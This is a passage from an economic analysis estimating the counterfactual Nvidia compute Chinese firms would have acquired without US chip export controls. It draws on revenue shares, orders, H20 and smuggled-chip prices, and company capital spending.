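| 2027, first nine months (to October 2026) | about $272 billion | about $230 billion | $18,000 | 12.8 |

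In Epoch AI's own model, Nvidia shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, together worth about 10.6 million H100e. The method here gives a higher figure for the same period, 11.7 million, partly because it includes the A100 and treats the money Chinese firms spent on H20s as if it had bought full-speed chips, as it would have in the counterfactual. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given slightly different counts, 4 million of the older chips and 3 million Blackwells, so an error of 10% to 20% in the totals would be unsurprising.

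### Totals at four shares

Multiplying each year's sales by a fixed Chinese share gives the following purchases, in millions of H100e.

| Nvidia fiscal year | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 2024 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2025 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 2026 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.22 |
| **Total to January 2026** | **1.4** | **2.2** | **2.9** | **3.6** |
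| 2027, first nine months | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 3.19 |
| **Total to October 2026** | **2.7** | **4.1** | **5.4** | **6.8** |

Chinese firms legally bought about 0.44 million H100e of Nvidia chips through the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's count. Even the total in the 10% column is three times that. Smuggled chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, bring the amount Chinese firms actually acquired to between 0.9 and 1.1 million, so at 10% the controls would have reduced their Nvidia compute by only a few hundred thousand H100e by then. At 20% the reduction is nearly 2 million. These totals leave out Chinese-made chips, which would have sold in smaller numbers if Nvidia's had been freely available.

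Most of the compute in the table comes from the years furthest from the start of the controls. Fiscal 2023 and 2024 together account for less than 6% of the total to October 2026, while the latest nine months account for almost half. The result therefore depends on China's share in 2025 and 2026, and the pre-control share matters only as a guide to that later share.

AMD chips add almost nothing to the total. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers purchased about 3,000 MI250X chips before the controls, or 582 H100e, which is less than 1% of what they bought in Nvidia A100s. Extending that trend gives a figure that rounds to zero in the table. This probably understates AMD's role, because the projection is based on sales from before AMD launched its MI300 series at the end of 2023, and the company had little AI business anywhere until then.

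### What the historical share covers

Press reports often put China's historical share of Nvidia's Data Center revenue at up to a quarter. On the company's earnings call in August 2023, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that Chinese demand was within its historical range of 20% to 25% of that revenue. In November she gave the same range for a wider group of countries, saying that sales to "China and other affected destinations" had contributed "approximately 20-25% of Data Center revenue over the past few quarters" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia sees Q4 sales of $20 billion*). The other destinations included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. A quarter is therefore probably too high for China alone, and Nvidia's annual figures are lower.

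China alone accounted for 19% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in fiscal 2023, the figure Epoch AI also uses, and 14% in fiscal 2024. The 14% averages two very different periods, because China's share fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the last quarter, after the October 2023 rule had stopped sales of the A800 and H800 (Lim 2024, *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*). If that means 5%, Chinese buyers spent about $0.9 billion in that quarter. They spent $6.7 billion over the whole year (14% of $47.5 billion), which leaves about $5.7 billion for the first three quarters, or about 20% of Nvidia's $29.1 billion Data Center revenue in that period.

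The share in those nine months, February to October 2023, is more informative than the pre-control share, which predates the generative AI boom that American buyers led. The boom was well under way by October 2023. Nvidia's quarterly Data Center revenue had quadrupled since January, from $3.6 billion to $14.5 billion, and Chinese buyers, who could still get the H800, had kept up. They made some of their purchases early because they expected a ban, so the underlying share may have been somewhat below 20%.

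There is less evidence from before the controls, and it includes a downturn. Only about eight months of Nvidia's fiscal 2023 came before the October 2022 rule. In the quarter that ended in July 2022, sales to Chinese hyperscale customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) fell by more than sales to North American ones rose. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results* reports that Nvidia blamed the fall on economic conditions in China, so Chinese demand could evidently weaken even without export controls.

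The objection about the boom is stronger for later years. Nvidia's quarterly Data Center revenue is now about 30 times what it was in the quarter to January 2023. A 20% share would have required Chinese firms to spend about $32 billion on Nvidia's computing hardware in fiscal 2026 and $46 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, compared with about $2 billion in fiscal 2023. Whether they could have afforded this depends on their capital spending, which has grown more slowly than that of American firms.

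Chinese companies also bought the early accelerators for more than language models. Internet companies used them to recommend videos and products, and other firms used them to recognize faces and objects in images. Nvidia still named recommendation engines among the main uses of its H100 generation in early 2024. All of these chips count toward holdings, regardless of use. But demand for recommendations grows with the number of users and the time they spend online, whereas language models drove most of the later growth in Nvidia's sales. Chinese firms' early share of Nvidia's sales came partly from recommendation and vision work, so it would not necessarily have held once language models dominated the market. Because the chips had these other uses, only part of the compute in the table would have gone to developing language models.

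### Billing and allocation

Nvidia breaks down revenue by region using billing addresses, which may not be where buyers use the chips. Many customers buy complete servers from manufacturers or distributors. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys the chips and builds servers for a Chinese cloud company, the sale can appear as Taiwanese. Billing data can also overstate Chinese purchases when a company billed in China or Hong Kong installs its chips elsewhere. Sales through foreign server makers are probably the larger source of error, so the data more likely understate Chinese purchases overall, but no one can measure the difference from Nvidia's published figures.

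A share of revenue is also a poor measure of demand when the seller cannot fill every order. According to Lim, Huang said in February 2024 that Nvidia had to "allocate" its chips fairly. China's 20% share in 2023 therefore reflects how Nvidia divided a limited supply. Chinese firms may have wanted considerably more chips than they got, and so may other buyers.

This defect matters less for a counterfactual. If supply was the limit, Nvidia would also have had to divide it among customers without the controls, and Chinese firms would have received only their share. When the October 2023 rule cut Chinese sales from about $2.9 billion to $0.9 billion in one quarter, sales to the rest of the world rose from $11.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Fortune (2023) had reported that Nvidia expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss. Some of the chips that Chinese firms could no longer buy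 presumably went to other customers.

The formula builds in this assumption, because it applies s to the revenue Nvidia really earned. Any extra chips for China come out of other buyers' deliveries. Suppose instead that Nvidia could have made additional chips for China while selling as much as it did to everyone else. If N stands for sales outside China, and China accounts for a share s of the enlarged total, then Chinese purchases are

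C = N × s ÷ (1 − s).

In a year when Nvidia sold nothing to China, the estimate rises by s ÷ (1 − s), which is 17.6% at a share of 15% and 25% at a share of 20%. The choice between the two formulas depends on how much packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory chipmakers could have obtained. As long as these were scarce, the original formula is more accurate.

### China's share of world capacity before the rules

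If China's share of the world's AI compute was already shrinking before October 2022, extending the earlier share would attribute to the controls a decline that had other causes. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset with Epoch AI that can be used to check whether the share was shrinking. It gives the locations of about 500 large systems that entered service between 2019 and early 2025, along with some older ones.

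| Date | China's share of performance in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | about 20% |
| Start of 2022 | about 40% |
| March 2025 | about 15% |

In these figures, China's share rose until the year of the first rule and fell afterward. But Pilz and colleagues doubt the 40% peak, because the dataset includes only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and a single large system can shift the shares. China's Sunway OceanLight, the first system in the data with more than 100,000 chips, may have had this effect. They were unsure whether to include it, because its processors are used mainly for general-purpose computing.

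The 2019 figure of 20% is more useful, though it rests on the same thin coverage. Nvidia's V100, the predecessor of the A100, made up more than 90% of installed performance in the dataset between 2019 and 2021, so China's share of capacity was then close to its share of Nvidia's best chips. The 20% is also close to the 19% in Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2023. Two independent sources therefore put China's share at about a fifth before the controls, and neither suggests that it had long been declining.

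This evidence alone cannot establish that the controls caused the later fall, because the American building boom began at almost the same time. The 15% share for 2025 is based on 16-bit performance and is too high for a comparison in H100e. The dataset's totals in H100e are 110,000 for China, 850,000 for the United States and 50,000 for the European Union, so China's share is at most 11%. Both shares are by location, so they leave out compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one that tracks individual large data centers.

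### Which share is defensible

A flat share of 15% is the most defensible assumption, with 10% and 20% as the lower and upper limits. 25% is the top of the range Kress gave, and Nvidia's figures for China alone in fiscal 2023 and 2024 were well below it. 20% fits the period up to October 2023, but using it for 2025 and 2026 assumes Chinese spending would have kept pace with the fastest growth in Nvidia's history.

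The main reason not to go much below 15% is that Chinese firms still accounted for about 13% of sales, by Epoch AI's estimate, from February 2024 to April 2025, when tighter rules limited them to the H20. In August 2024 Kress said that China's share remained below its level before the controls (Li, 2024, *Intensely Competitive China Market Contributes a Lot to Our Revenue*). An H20 cost about $12,000 and counts as 0.15 H100e, so these buyers paid some $80,000 per H100e, nearly three times what an H100 buyer paid. They would probably have spent at least as much if they could have bought the H100, although fear of another ban inflated some of these orders too.

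No such guide exists from the spring of 2025 on, because Chinese firms have bought few Nvidia chips legally since then. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest quarterly forecast assumes no data-center compute revenue from China. A share of 10% for these years is low by historical standards but not implausible. It would mean that Chinese purchases grew considerably more slowly than American ones.

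Varying the share to fit the evidence gives nearly the same answer as a flat 15%. With a share of 19% for fiscal 2023, 20% for 2024, 15% for 2025 and 10% to 15% after that, Chinese firms would have bought 1.8 to 2.2 million H100e from Nvidia by January 2026 and 3.1 to 4.1 million by October 2026. A flat 15% gives 2.2 million and 4.1 million. Limits of 10% and 20% widen the range to 1.4–2.9 million by January and 2.7–5.4 million by October.

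## What orders and stockpiles reveal about demand

The sales trend depends on an assumed Chinese share of Nvidia's sales. Orders placed since October 2022 are more direct evidence of demand, because they show how much Chinese firms would pay even for restricted chips. But orders can overstate or understate demand. Chinese buyers ordered some chips early because they feared a ban, and they may have ordered more than they needed because they expected Nvidia to deliver only part of the order. At other times they ordered less because the chip on offer was weak. Completed purchases are more reliable, so the estimate starts with them.

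### Completed purchases

Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of the chips Nvidia made for China. The spending figures use assumed prices of $12,000 for an A800 or H20 and $30,000 for an H800.

| Quarter | Chips | Units | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | A800 | 28,000 | $0.3 billion |
| Q1 2023 | A800, H800 | 37,000 | $0.6 billion |
| Q2 2023 | A800, H800 | 59,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Q3 2023 | A800, H800 | 85,000 | $2.0 billion |
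| Q4 2023 | A800, H800 | 29,000 | $0.7 billion |
| Q1 2024 | H20 | 139,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | H20 | 224,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Q3 2024 | H20 | 274,000 | $3.3 billion |
| Q4 2024 | H20 | 325,000 | $3.9 billion |
| Q1 2025 | H20 | 362,000 | $4.3 billion |
| Q2 2025 | H20 | 153,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Q3 2025 | H20 | 17,000 | $0.2 billion |

Epoch AI spread Nvidia's fiscal quarters over calendar quarters, which blurs the figures around each ban.

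The A800s and H800s together cost $4.9 billion and supply 155,000 H100e, or about $32,000 per H100e. That is close to what an H100 cost elsewhere, so until October 2023 the controls barely changed what Chinese firms paid for raw throughput.

Before the US tightened export controls in October 2023, Chinese companies planned to keep buying Nvidia chips. That August, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of them, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. The October rule then banned exports of the A800 and H800 to China. In 2024 Chinese firms spent $11.6 billion on the much weaker H20, nearly three times what the four companies had ordered for that year. Fear of a ban may have hastened the 2023 orders, but they were still smaller than what Chinese firms later spent.

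H20 purchases came to 1.5 million chips, worth $17.9 billion and 224,000 H100e. AMD sold only about 32,500 of its comparable MI308X.

The research firm IDC estimated much higher Chinese shipments, at 2.2 million Nvidia cards and 160,000 AMD units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. These figures probably describe 2025, because IDC's 812,000 for Huawei matches Epoch AI's estimate for that year. Epoch AI estimates only about 530,000 H20s in 2025. IDC may be counting cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI leaves out, and perhaps smuggled chips. If the other 1.7 million Nvidia cards were each as fast as an H20, they would add 250,000 H100e.

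### What the same money would have bought

H20 buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent of compute. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 at about $28,200 in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025. At those prices, the $11.6 billion that Chinese firms spent on H20s in 2024 would have bought 410,000 H100s, and the $6.4 billion they spent in 2025 would have bought another 250,000. The total of 660,000 is three times the compute they got from the H20s. Epoch AI's price ranges for the H100 give a total between 570,000 and 750,000.

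Including server costs makes the difference larger. Epoch AI cites a 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate that an H100 server cost about $34,000 per chip, including $24,000 for the chip itself. If the other $10,000 was the same for an H20, Chinese firms spent about $33 billion on H20 servers. That sum would have bought servers with 880,000 H100s, which would have had four times the throughput of the H20s.

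The comparison reverses in the H20's favor when it is based on memory bandwidth. An H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second and an H100 moves 3.35, and the same money buys more than twice as many H20s.

| For $17.9 billion | H20s | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 660,000 |
| 8-bit throughput | 224,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.0 million TB/s | 2.2 million TB/s |

Chinese firms got 2.7 times as much bandwidth from H20s as they would have from H100s for the same money. The H200 has more bandwidth per chip, at 4.8 terabytes per second, but even at the H100's price, the same money would have bought only 3.2 million terabytes per second. A 2025 paper by the Institute for Progress describes the H20 as about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is almost exactly the ratio of their bandwidths. By that measure, 1.5 million H20s can do as much inference as 1.8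 million H100s.

The H20 was a bargain for Chinese firms because Nvidia cut its price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that the H20 cost more to make than an H100 because of its larger memory, but sold for half the price. Distributors in China charged roughly 100,000 yuan for it, while Huawei's 910B could cost more than 120,000. Without the controls, Nvidia would have had no reason to make the H20, let alone discount it. On a fixed budget, the October 2023 rule therefore reduced Chinese firms' training throughput by about 440,000 H100e but increased their inference capacity.

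A fixed budget is a cautious assumption, since firms would probably have spent more if throughput had cost less. Supply would not have prevented them from buying 660,000 H100s instead of 1.5 million H20s, since the H100s take less manufacturing capacity.

### The rush of early 2025

In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips, according to a report by The Information cited by the Institute for Progress. The order would have taken 11 months to fill at Nvidia's delivery rate at the time. Buyers had reason to hurry, both because DeepSeek's new models had increased the need for inference and because American officials were discussing a ban on the H20. It is unclear from the order's size how much each reason contributed.

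Pull-forward, or early buying in fear of a ban, hardly appears in deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites analyst Claus Aasholm's estimate that H20 sales were growing by 50% a quarter. In Epoch AI's figures, however, growth fell steadily from 61% in the second quarter of 2024 to 11% in the first quarter of 2025. Buyers can double an order in a day, but Nvidia needs months to make the chips, so completed purchases contain less pull-forward than orders do.

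When Washington imposed its licence requirement in April 2025, Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge (Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). Companies record unsold stock at cost, so if an H20 cost Nvidia half its selling price, the charge represents chips that would have sold for $11 billion, or about 900,000 chips. Nvidia had evidently trusted the orders enough to commit its own money to most of them.

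Nvidia's results for that quarter support this reading. The company lowered the charge to $4.5 billion, but said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. Together with the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold before the rule, these come to about $15 billion over six months, close to the $16 billion The Information reported.

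AMD's losses show that it had been about to sell far more in China than its past sales suggest. Epoch AI notes that AMD took an $800 million charge on the MI308X and put the effect on its annual revenue at $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. The 32,500 chips AMD had sold were worth only about $400 million if priced like the unrestricted MI300X, at about $12,500 each. At that price, the lost annual revenue is equivalent to 120,000 to 144,000 MI300Xs. Epoch AI counts each MI300X as 1.3 H100e, which brings the total to 160,000 to 190,000 H100e a year, almost none of which is reflected in the sales trend.

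### Averaging out early purchases

Pull-forward moves purchases from after a ban to before it but does not change their total. Suppose buyers would have spent D per quarter without fear of a ban, but moved purchases worth F forward. They spend nD + F in the n quarters before the ban and nD − F in the n quarters after it. The average over all 2n quarters is D, whatever the size of F. Using equal periods before and after the ban also keeps steady growth from distorting the result.

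Chinese firms spent $2.0 billion in the quarter just before the October 2023 rule, compared with an average of $1.4 billion over the two quarters on either side of the rule and $1.6 billion over the four quarters on either side. Buying early to get ahead of the rule may therefore have inflated that quarter's purchases by 30% to 40%. China then accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue. Correcting for the early buying would lower that share to 14% to 15%, close to the flat 15% that best fits the sales trend.

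The average probably corrects too much for early buying, because it attributes the whole fall in spending after October 2023 to purchases buyers had already made. Spending also fell because Nvidia had no new chip ready for China until early 2024, and the chip it then sold was weaker.

The problem is worse for the April 2025 rule, because afterward Chinese firms could buy almost nothing legally, however much they wanted. H20 spending averaged $9.0 billion a year over 2024 and 2025, which is best read as a minimum. Spending in the four quarters before the rule was $14.2 billion, including any pull-forward. So underlying demand for the H20 was probably between $9 billion and $14 billion a year. That money would have bought 600,000 to 950,000 H100e of Nvidia B200s a year, at about $15,000 per H100e.

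### Orders for 2026

After Washington agreed to allow H200 sales, companies applied for licences to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them between December 2025 and May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

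Few of these chips arrived, mainly because of Beijing's own limits. The licence records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James adds that each company's US licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

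Chinese firms' requests to their own government imply a smaller figure, more than 400,000 H200s. In July, Beijing was considering purchases of 200,000, less than half of what the firms had requested (Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*).

The table values each figure as if every chip were an H200 at $25,600, Epoch AI's 2025 average price for the H100 and H200. Some of the licensed chips were AMD's, and the licences may include slower models, so the first two rows are upper limits.

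| Measure of demand | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Licences sought in Washington | 3.4 million | $87 billion |
| Licences granted by May 2026 | 880,000 | $23 billion |
| Requests to Beijing, July 2026 | over 400,000 | over $10 billion |

The requests to Beijing are the most believable lower estimate of the three, since they are in line with the $9 billion to $14 billion a year that firms had been willing to spend on H20s. They may be too low, because firms had reason to ask only for what officials might approve. The licence applications are probably far too high, because an application does not oblige anyone to buy and several sellers may apply to supply the same customer.

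Without controls, Chinese firms would have bought newer chips than the H200. IFP calculates that the H200 delivers 70% of the B300's 8-bit throughput per dollar. So the same $10 billion would have bought about 1.4 times as much compute if Nvidia had been free to sell the B300, its newest chip.

### Rationing and waiting

Orders are least reliable when buyers know the product is scarce. A buyer that wants D chips and expects to receive a fraction f of its order has reason to order D ÷ f. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card US rules allow, for over $35 billion (summarized in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Total Chinese orders had passed 6 million cards, but one source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027.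 Another said Nvidia had warned its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they ordered.

If buyers foresaw this and inflated their orders, they wanted only 300,000 to 600,000 cards, worth $3 billion to $7 billion. If they meant every order, they wanted 6 million, worth $68 billion. The order book alone cannot narrow that range. It does show that demand exceeded supply, since buyers have little reason to inflate orders for a product that is easy to get.

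Orders understate demand when buyers are waiting for a better product. In 2025 Chinese firms showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a card that Nvidia had cut down to meet US export rules. According to Stan, they were hoping that Washington would allow something better. When that hope faded and compute remained scarce, they ordered the card's successor by the million. An analyst looking only at the weak orders of 2025 would have wrongly concluded that Chinese firms had enough compute.

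The risk of losing a licence also lowers demand, because a firm that builds a data center around a chip needs to know it can buy more of them later. Nvidia's shortages may have kept completed purchases below demand. The average of $9 billion a year is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Black-market prices

Prices for smuggled chips are harder to inflate than orders, because buyers actually paid them. A price above Nvidia's own shows that some buyers were willing to cover a smuggler's costs, risk and profit to get a chip. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. In three cases where it lists both the number of chips and their resale value, buyers paid between $48,000 and $51,500 per chip. The markup was about 30% in one of these cases and about 100% in another.

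Epoch AI also cites "street" prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, though it considers the top of that range unrepresentative. It assumes a normal price of $25,000 to $35,000.

Chinese-made chips became more expensive too. The average price of Cambricon's main accelerator rose by 26% in 2025, the year Washington stopped H20 sales. Part of the increase may reflect the end of a discount for ByteDance, which was almost the only large customer in 2024.

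Judging by prices, buyers treated the H20 mainly as an inference chip. A legal H20 cost $80,000 per H100e of throughput, while a smuggled H100 cost $50,000. Firms still bought far more H20s, partly because they were available in large numbers, with Nvidia's support and no legal risk to the seller. Memory bandwidth for inference probably mattered too, since it cost $3,000 per terabyte per second on an H20 and about $15,000 on a smuggled H100.

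A markup on smuggled chips shows that demand went unmet but not how much, since some firms that would have paid Nvidia's price would not pay a smuggler's. But the same-money calculation also works for smuggled chips. If buyers paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, their money would have bought 1.5 to 2 times as much compute from Nvidia, or 0.7 to 1.3 million H100e instead of the 450,000 to 660,000 smuggled through 2025.

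Adding up everything Chinese firms spent on Nvidia chips through 2025, at normal prices for unrestricted chips, gives the following totals in H100e.

| Spending on | Bought in fact | Same money without chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 62,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 and H800 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
| H20 | 224,000 | 660,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000–660,000 | 680,000–1,320,000 |
| Total | 0.9–1.1 million | 1.6–2.2 million |

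On the same budget, Chinese firms would have owned 0.7 to 1.1 million H100e more in Nvidia chips. That would bring the total to 1.6 to 2.2 million, which is within the 1.4 to 2.9 million estimated from the sales trend for about the same period. Both methods use Epoch AI's price estimates, so they are only partly independent. The same-budget estimate is more conservative because it assumes that Chinese firms would not have spent more if they could buy cheaper and better chips. It also leaves out any spending they would have moved from Huawei to Nvidia, and it converts H20 spending at H100 prices even for 2025, when the B200 offered more compute per dollar.

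## What Chinese firms could and would have paid for

A 20% share of Nvidia's sales would have cost Chinese firms about $32 billion in the year to January 2026. Their capital spending, or capex, indicates whether they could have paid that. Capex is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. It also gives another way to estimate counterfactual holdings. Let K be a year's capex, a the share of it that goes to accelerators, and p, as before, the price of one H100e. The budget would have bought

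C = K × a ÷ p.

This method needs no assumption about China's share of Nvidia's sales. Its weak point is K, because firms that cannot buy good chips may budget less. If they did, the controls lowered observed capex, and the formula gives too low a figure.

### Capital spending in the two countries

The investment manager Capital Group estimates that capex will rise from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026 at major US technology companies, and from $57 billion to $118 billion at their Chinese counterparts (cited in Lee 2026, *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*). For earlier years, Jinduan Research Institute, a Chinese commentary outlet, compares Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with seven Chinese internet companies in *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated for his newsletter, ChinAI.

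| Period | US companies | Chinese companies | US-to-China ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | 6 | Jinduan, in ChinAI |
| Five years to 2024 | 5.36 trillion yuan | 630 billion yuan | 8.5 | Jinduan, in ChinAI |
| 2024 | – | – | 10 | Jinduan, in ChinAI |
| 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 | Capital Group, in Lee |
| 2026 (estimate) | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 | Capital Group, in Lee |

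Excluding ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest spenders, American companies outspent Chinese ones by a factor of 6 in 2020, 10 in 2024 and about 12 in 2025. The gap seems to narrow after 2024 in the original figures only because the two sources cover different companies. Ding points out that Jinduan left out ByteDance. Capital Group almost certainly included it, since Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together spent only about $31 billion in 2025, so the 2025 ratio above subtracts ByteDance's $21 billion.

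The companies' own reports show that Chinese spending moved unevenly. Tencent's capex reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) ("Capital spending of 81.4 billion, up 527%"). Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan that quarter, down from 67.7 billion in the previous one. The table gives capex in billions of yuan. Most of the earlier figures are calculated from the growth rates reported with the later ones.

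| Quarter | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | about 23 (average for the half-year) | 38.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 19.6 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 31.9 | 32.8, including Baidu |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9 | 67.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $18 billion, or 11% of the $164.9 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent. Baidu adds little, since its net profit that quarter was only 2.3 billion yuan.

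Capex excludes rent, which has become a large cost. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Without prepayments for computing power, it would have been 16.9 billion, so the prepayments came to 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capex. Tencent counted them as operating costs, which suggests they were mostly for rented capacity. Without the controls, Tencent would have spent some of that money on buying chips, but the formula doesn't count it.

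### ByteDance's 2026 budget

ByteDance is private and does not publish its capex. Press reports of its 2026 figure range from $23 billion to $70 billion, mostly because they describe different stages of planning.

| Reported in | Capex for 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | Preliminary plan |
| Early May 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Raised plan |
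| Late May 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Under discussion |

The first figure comes from a Financial Times report, which also put ByteDance's 2025 capex at 150 billion yuan, or about $21 billion (Malik, 2025, *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*). *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) attributes the May increase to a stronger commitment to AI and higher memory chip prices. The $70 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026).

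Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI* treats the $70 billion as the total for 2026 and 2027, which is probably a mistake. Bloomberg's article says "this year", and Outlook Business' *TikTok Parent ByteDance Eyes Record $20 Bn Loan for AI Expansion* relays a separate figure of up to $100 billion for 2027.

The $70 billion is best treated as a ceiling. ByteDance earned $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, and borrowed $29.6 billion in September. A full year's profit at that rate plus the loan would total about $70 billion. Bloomberg describes the spending under discussion as more than double the 2025 level, which means at least $42 billion.

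A working figure of about $45 billion for ByteDance also fits Capital Group's total of $118 billion. If Tencent and Alibaba spend as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third, those two and Baidu will spend roughly $68 billion for the year. That leaves about $50 billion for ByteDance and smaller companies.

### What the 2025 budget would have bought

The low value for K, $52 billion, is the sum of ByteDance's $21 billion and the estimated $31 billion for Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The middle value is Capital Group's $57 billion. The high value is Bank of America's estimate of 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) for China's AI capex, quoted in Reuters' *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025). Because this estimate covers the whole country, it presumably includes telecom carriers and state projects.

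ByteDance's 2026 plan is the best guide to a, the share of capex spent on accelerators. ByteDance set aside about 85 billion of the 160 billion yuan for AI processors, or 53% (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The share is probably lower at Tencent and Alibaba, whose capex also covers land and ordinary servers, so the table uses 35% to 50%. The table uses 2025 prices for unrestricted Nvidia chips. The high price is the average for an H100, the low price is the cost of an H100e bought as B200s, and the middle price reflects the mix of chips Nvidia sold.

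| For 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex (K) | $52 billion | $57 billion | $98 billion |
| Share spent on accelerators (a) | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Spending on accelerators | $18 billion | $26 billion | $49 billion |
| Price per H100e (p) | $25,600 | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| Compute bought, in H100e | 0.7 million | 1.4 million | 3.3 million |

The middle figure is the most credible. The high figure combines a national budget with ByteDance's approximate chip share and the lowest price. The low figure assumes that Chinese firms would have kept buying an aging chip when a cheaper source of compute was available.

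Actual purchases support the middle figure for spending. In 2025 Chinese buyers spent $6.4 billion on H20s. The 812,000 chips Huawei shipped would have cost nearly $14 billion at 120,000 yuan each. The 480,000 H100e that smugglers brought in would have cost about $8.5 billion at the price in the Supermicro case. The total is about $29 billion, somewhat above the middle figure of $26 billion. A higher total is expected because some of Huawei's customers were state-owned companies outside Capital Group's sample.

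For that money, Chinese owners gained about 1 million H100e during 2025. With unrestricted chips, the large technology companies alone would have gained about 1.4 million. The $26 billion equals 16% of Nvidia's computing revenue for nearly the same period, so Chinese firms could have paid for the 15% share used to extend the sales trend without spending more than they did. A 20% share would have required capex of about $71 billion, a quarter above the actual level.

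### The case that money and demand were the limit

The Jinduan article calls the controls mostly an "excuse". It concedes that Chinese companies cannot buy the most advanced chips or rely on supply, which makes long-term investment difficult. But it calls the restrictions "only a small factor" and blames the companies' own reluctance to invest. Its main example is Tencent, which spent a net 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments in 2024, more than twice its capex. It also cites DeepSeek, whose strong models suggested that a company could make progress without the best hardware.

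Ding cautions that the article gives no sources for several claims, including that no more than 15% of Chinese companies have adopted AI, compared with 78% in the United States. He could trace only the 78% figure.

Reuters makes a more careful commercial argument, starting with the size of the market. China accounts for about a tenth of global cloud sales. Analysts expected Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud units to bring in more than $100 billion each in the fiscal year then under way, against $21 billion for Alibaba's. American companies can also sell capacity worldwide, whereas Chinese cloud companies earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Lee cites. A new data center in China therefore has fewer potential customers.

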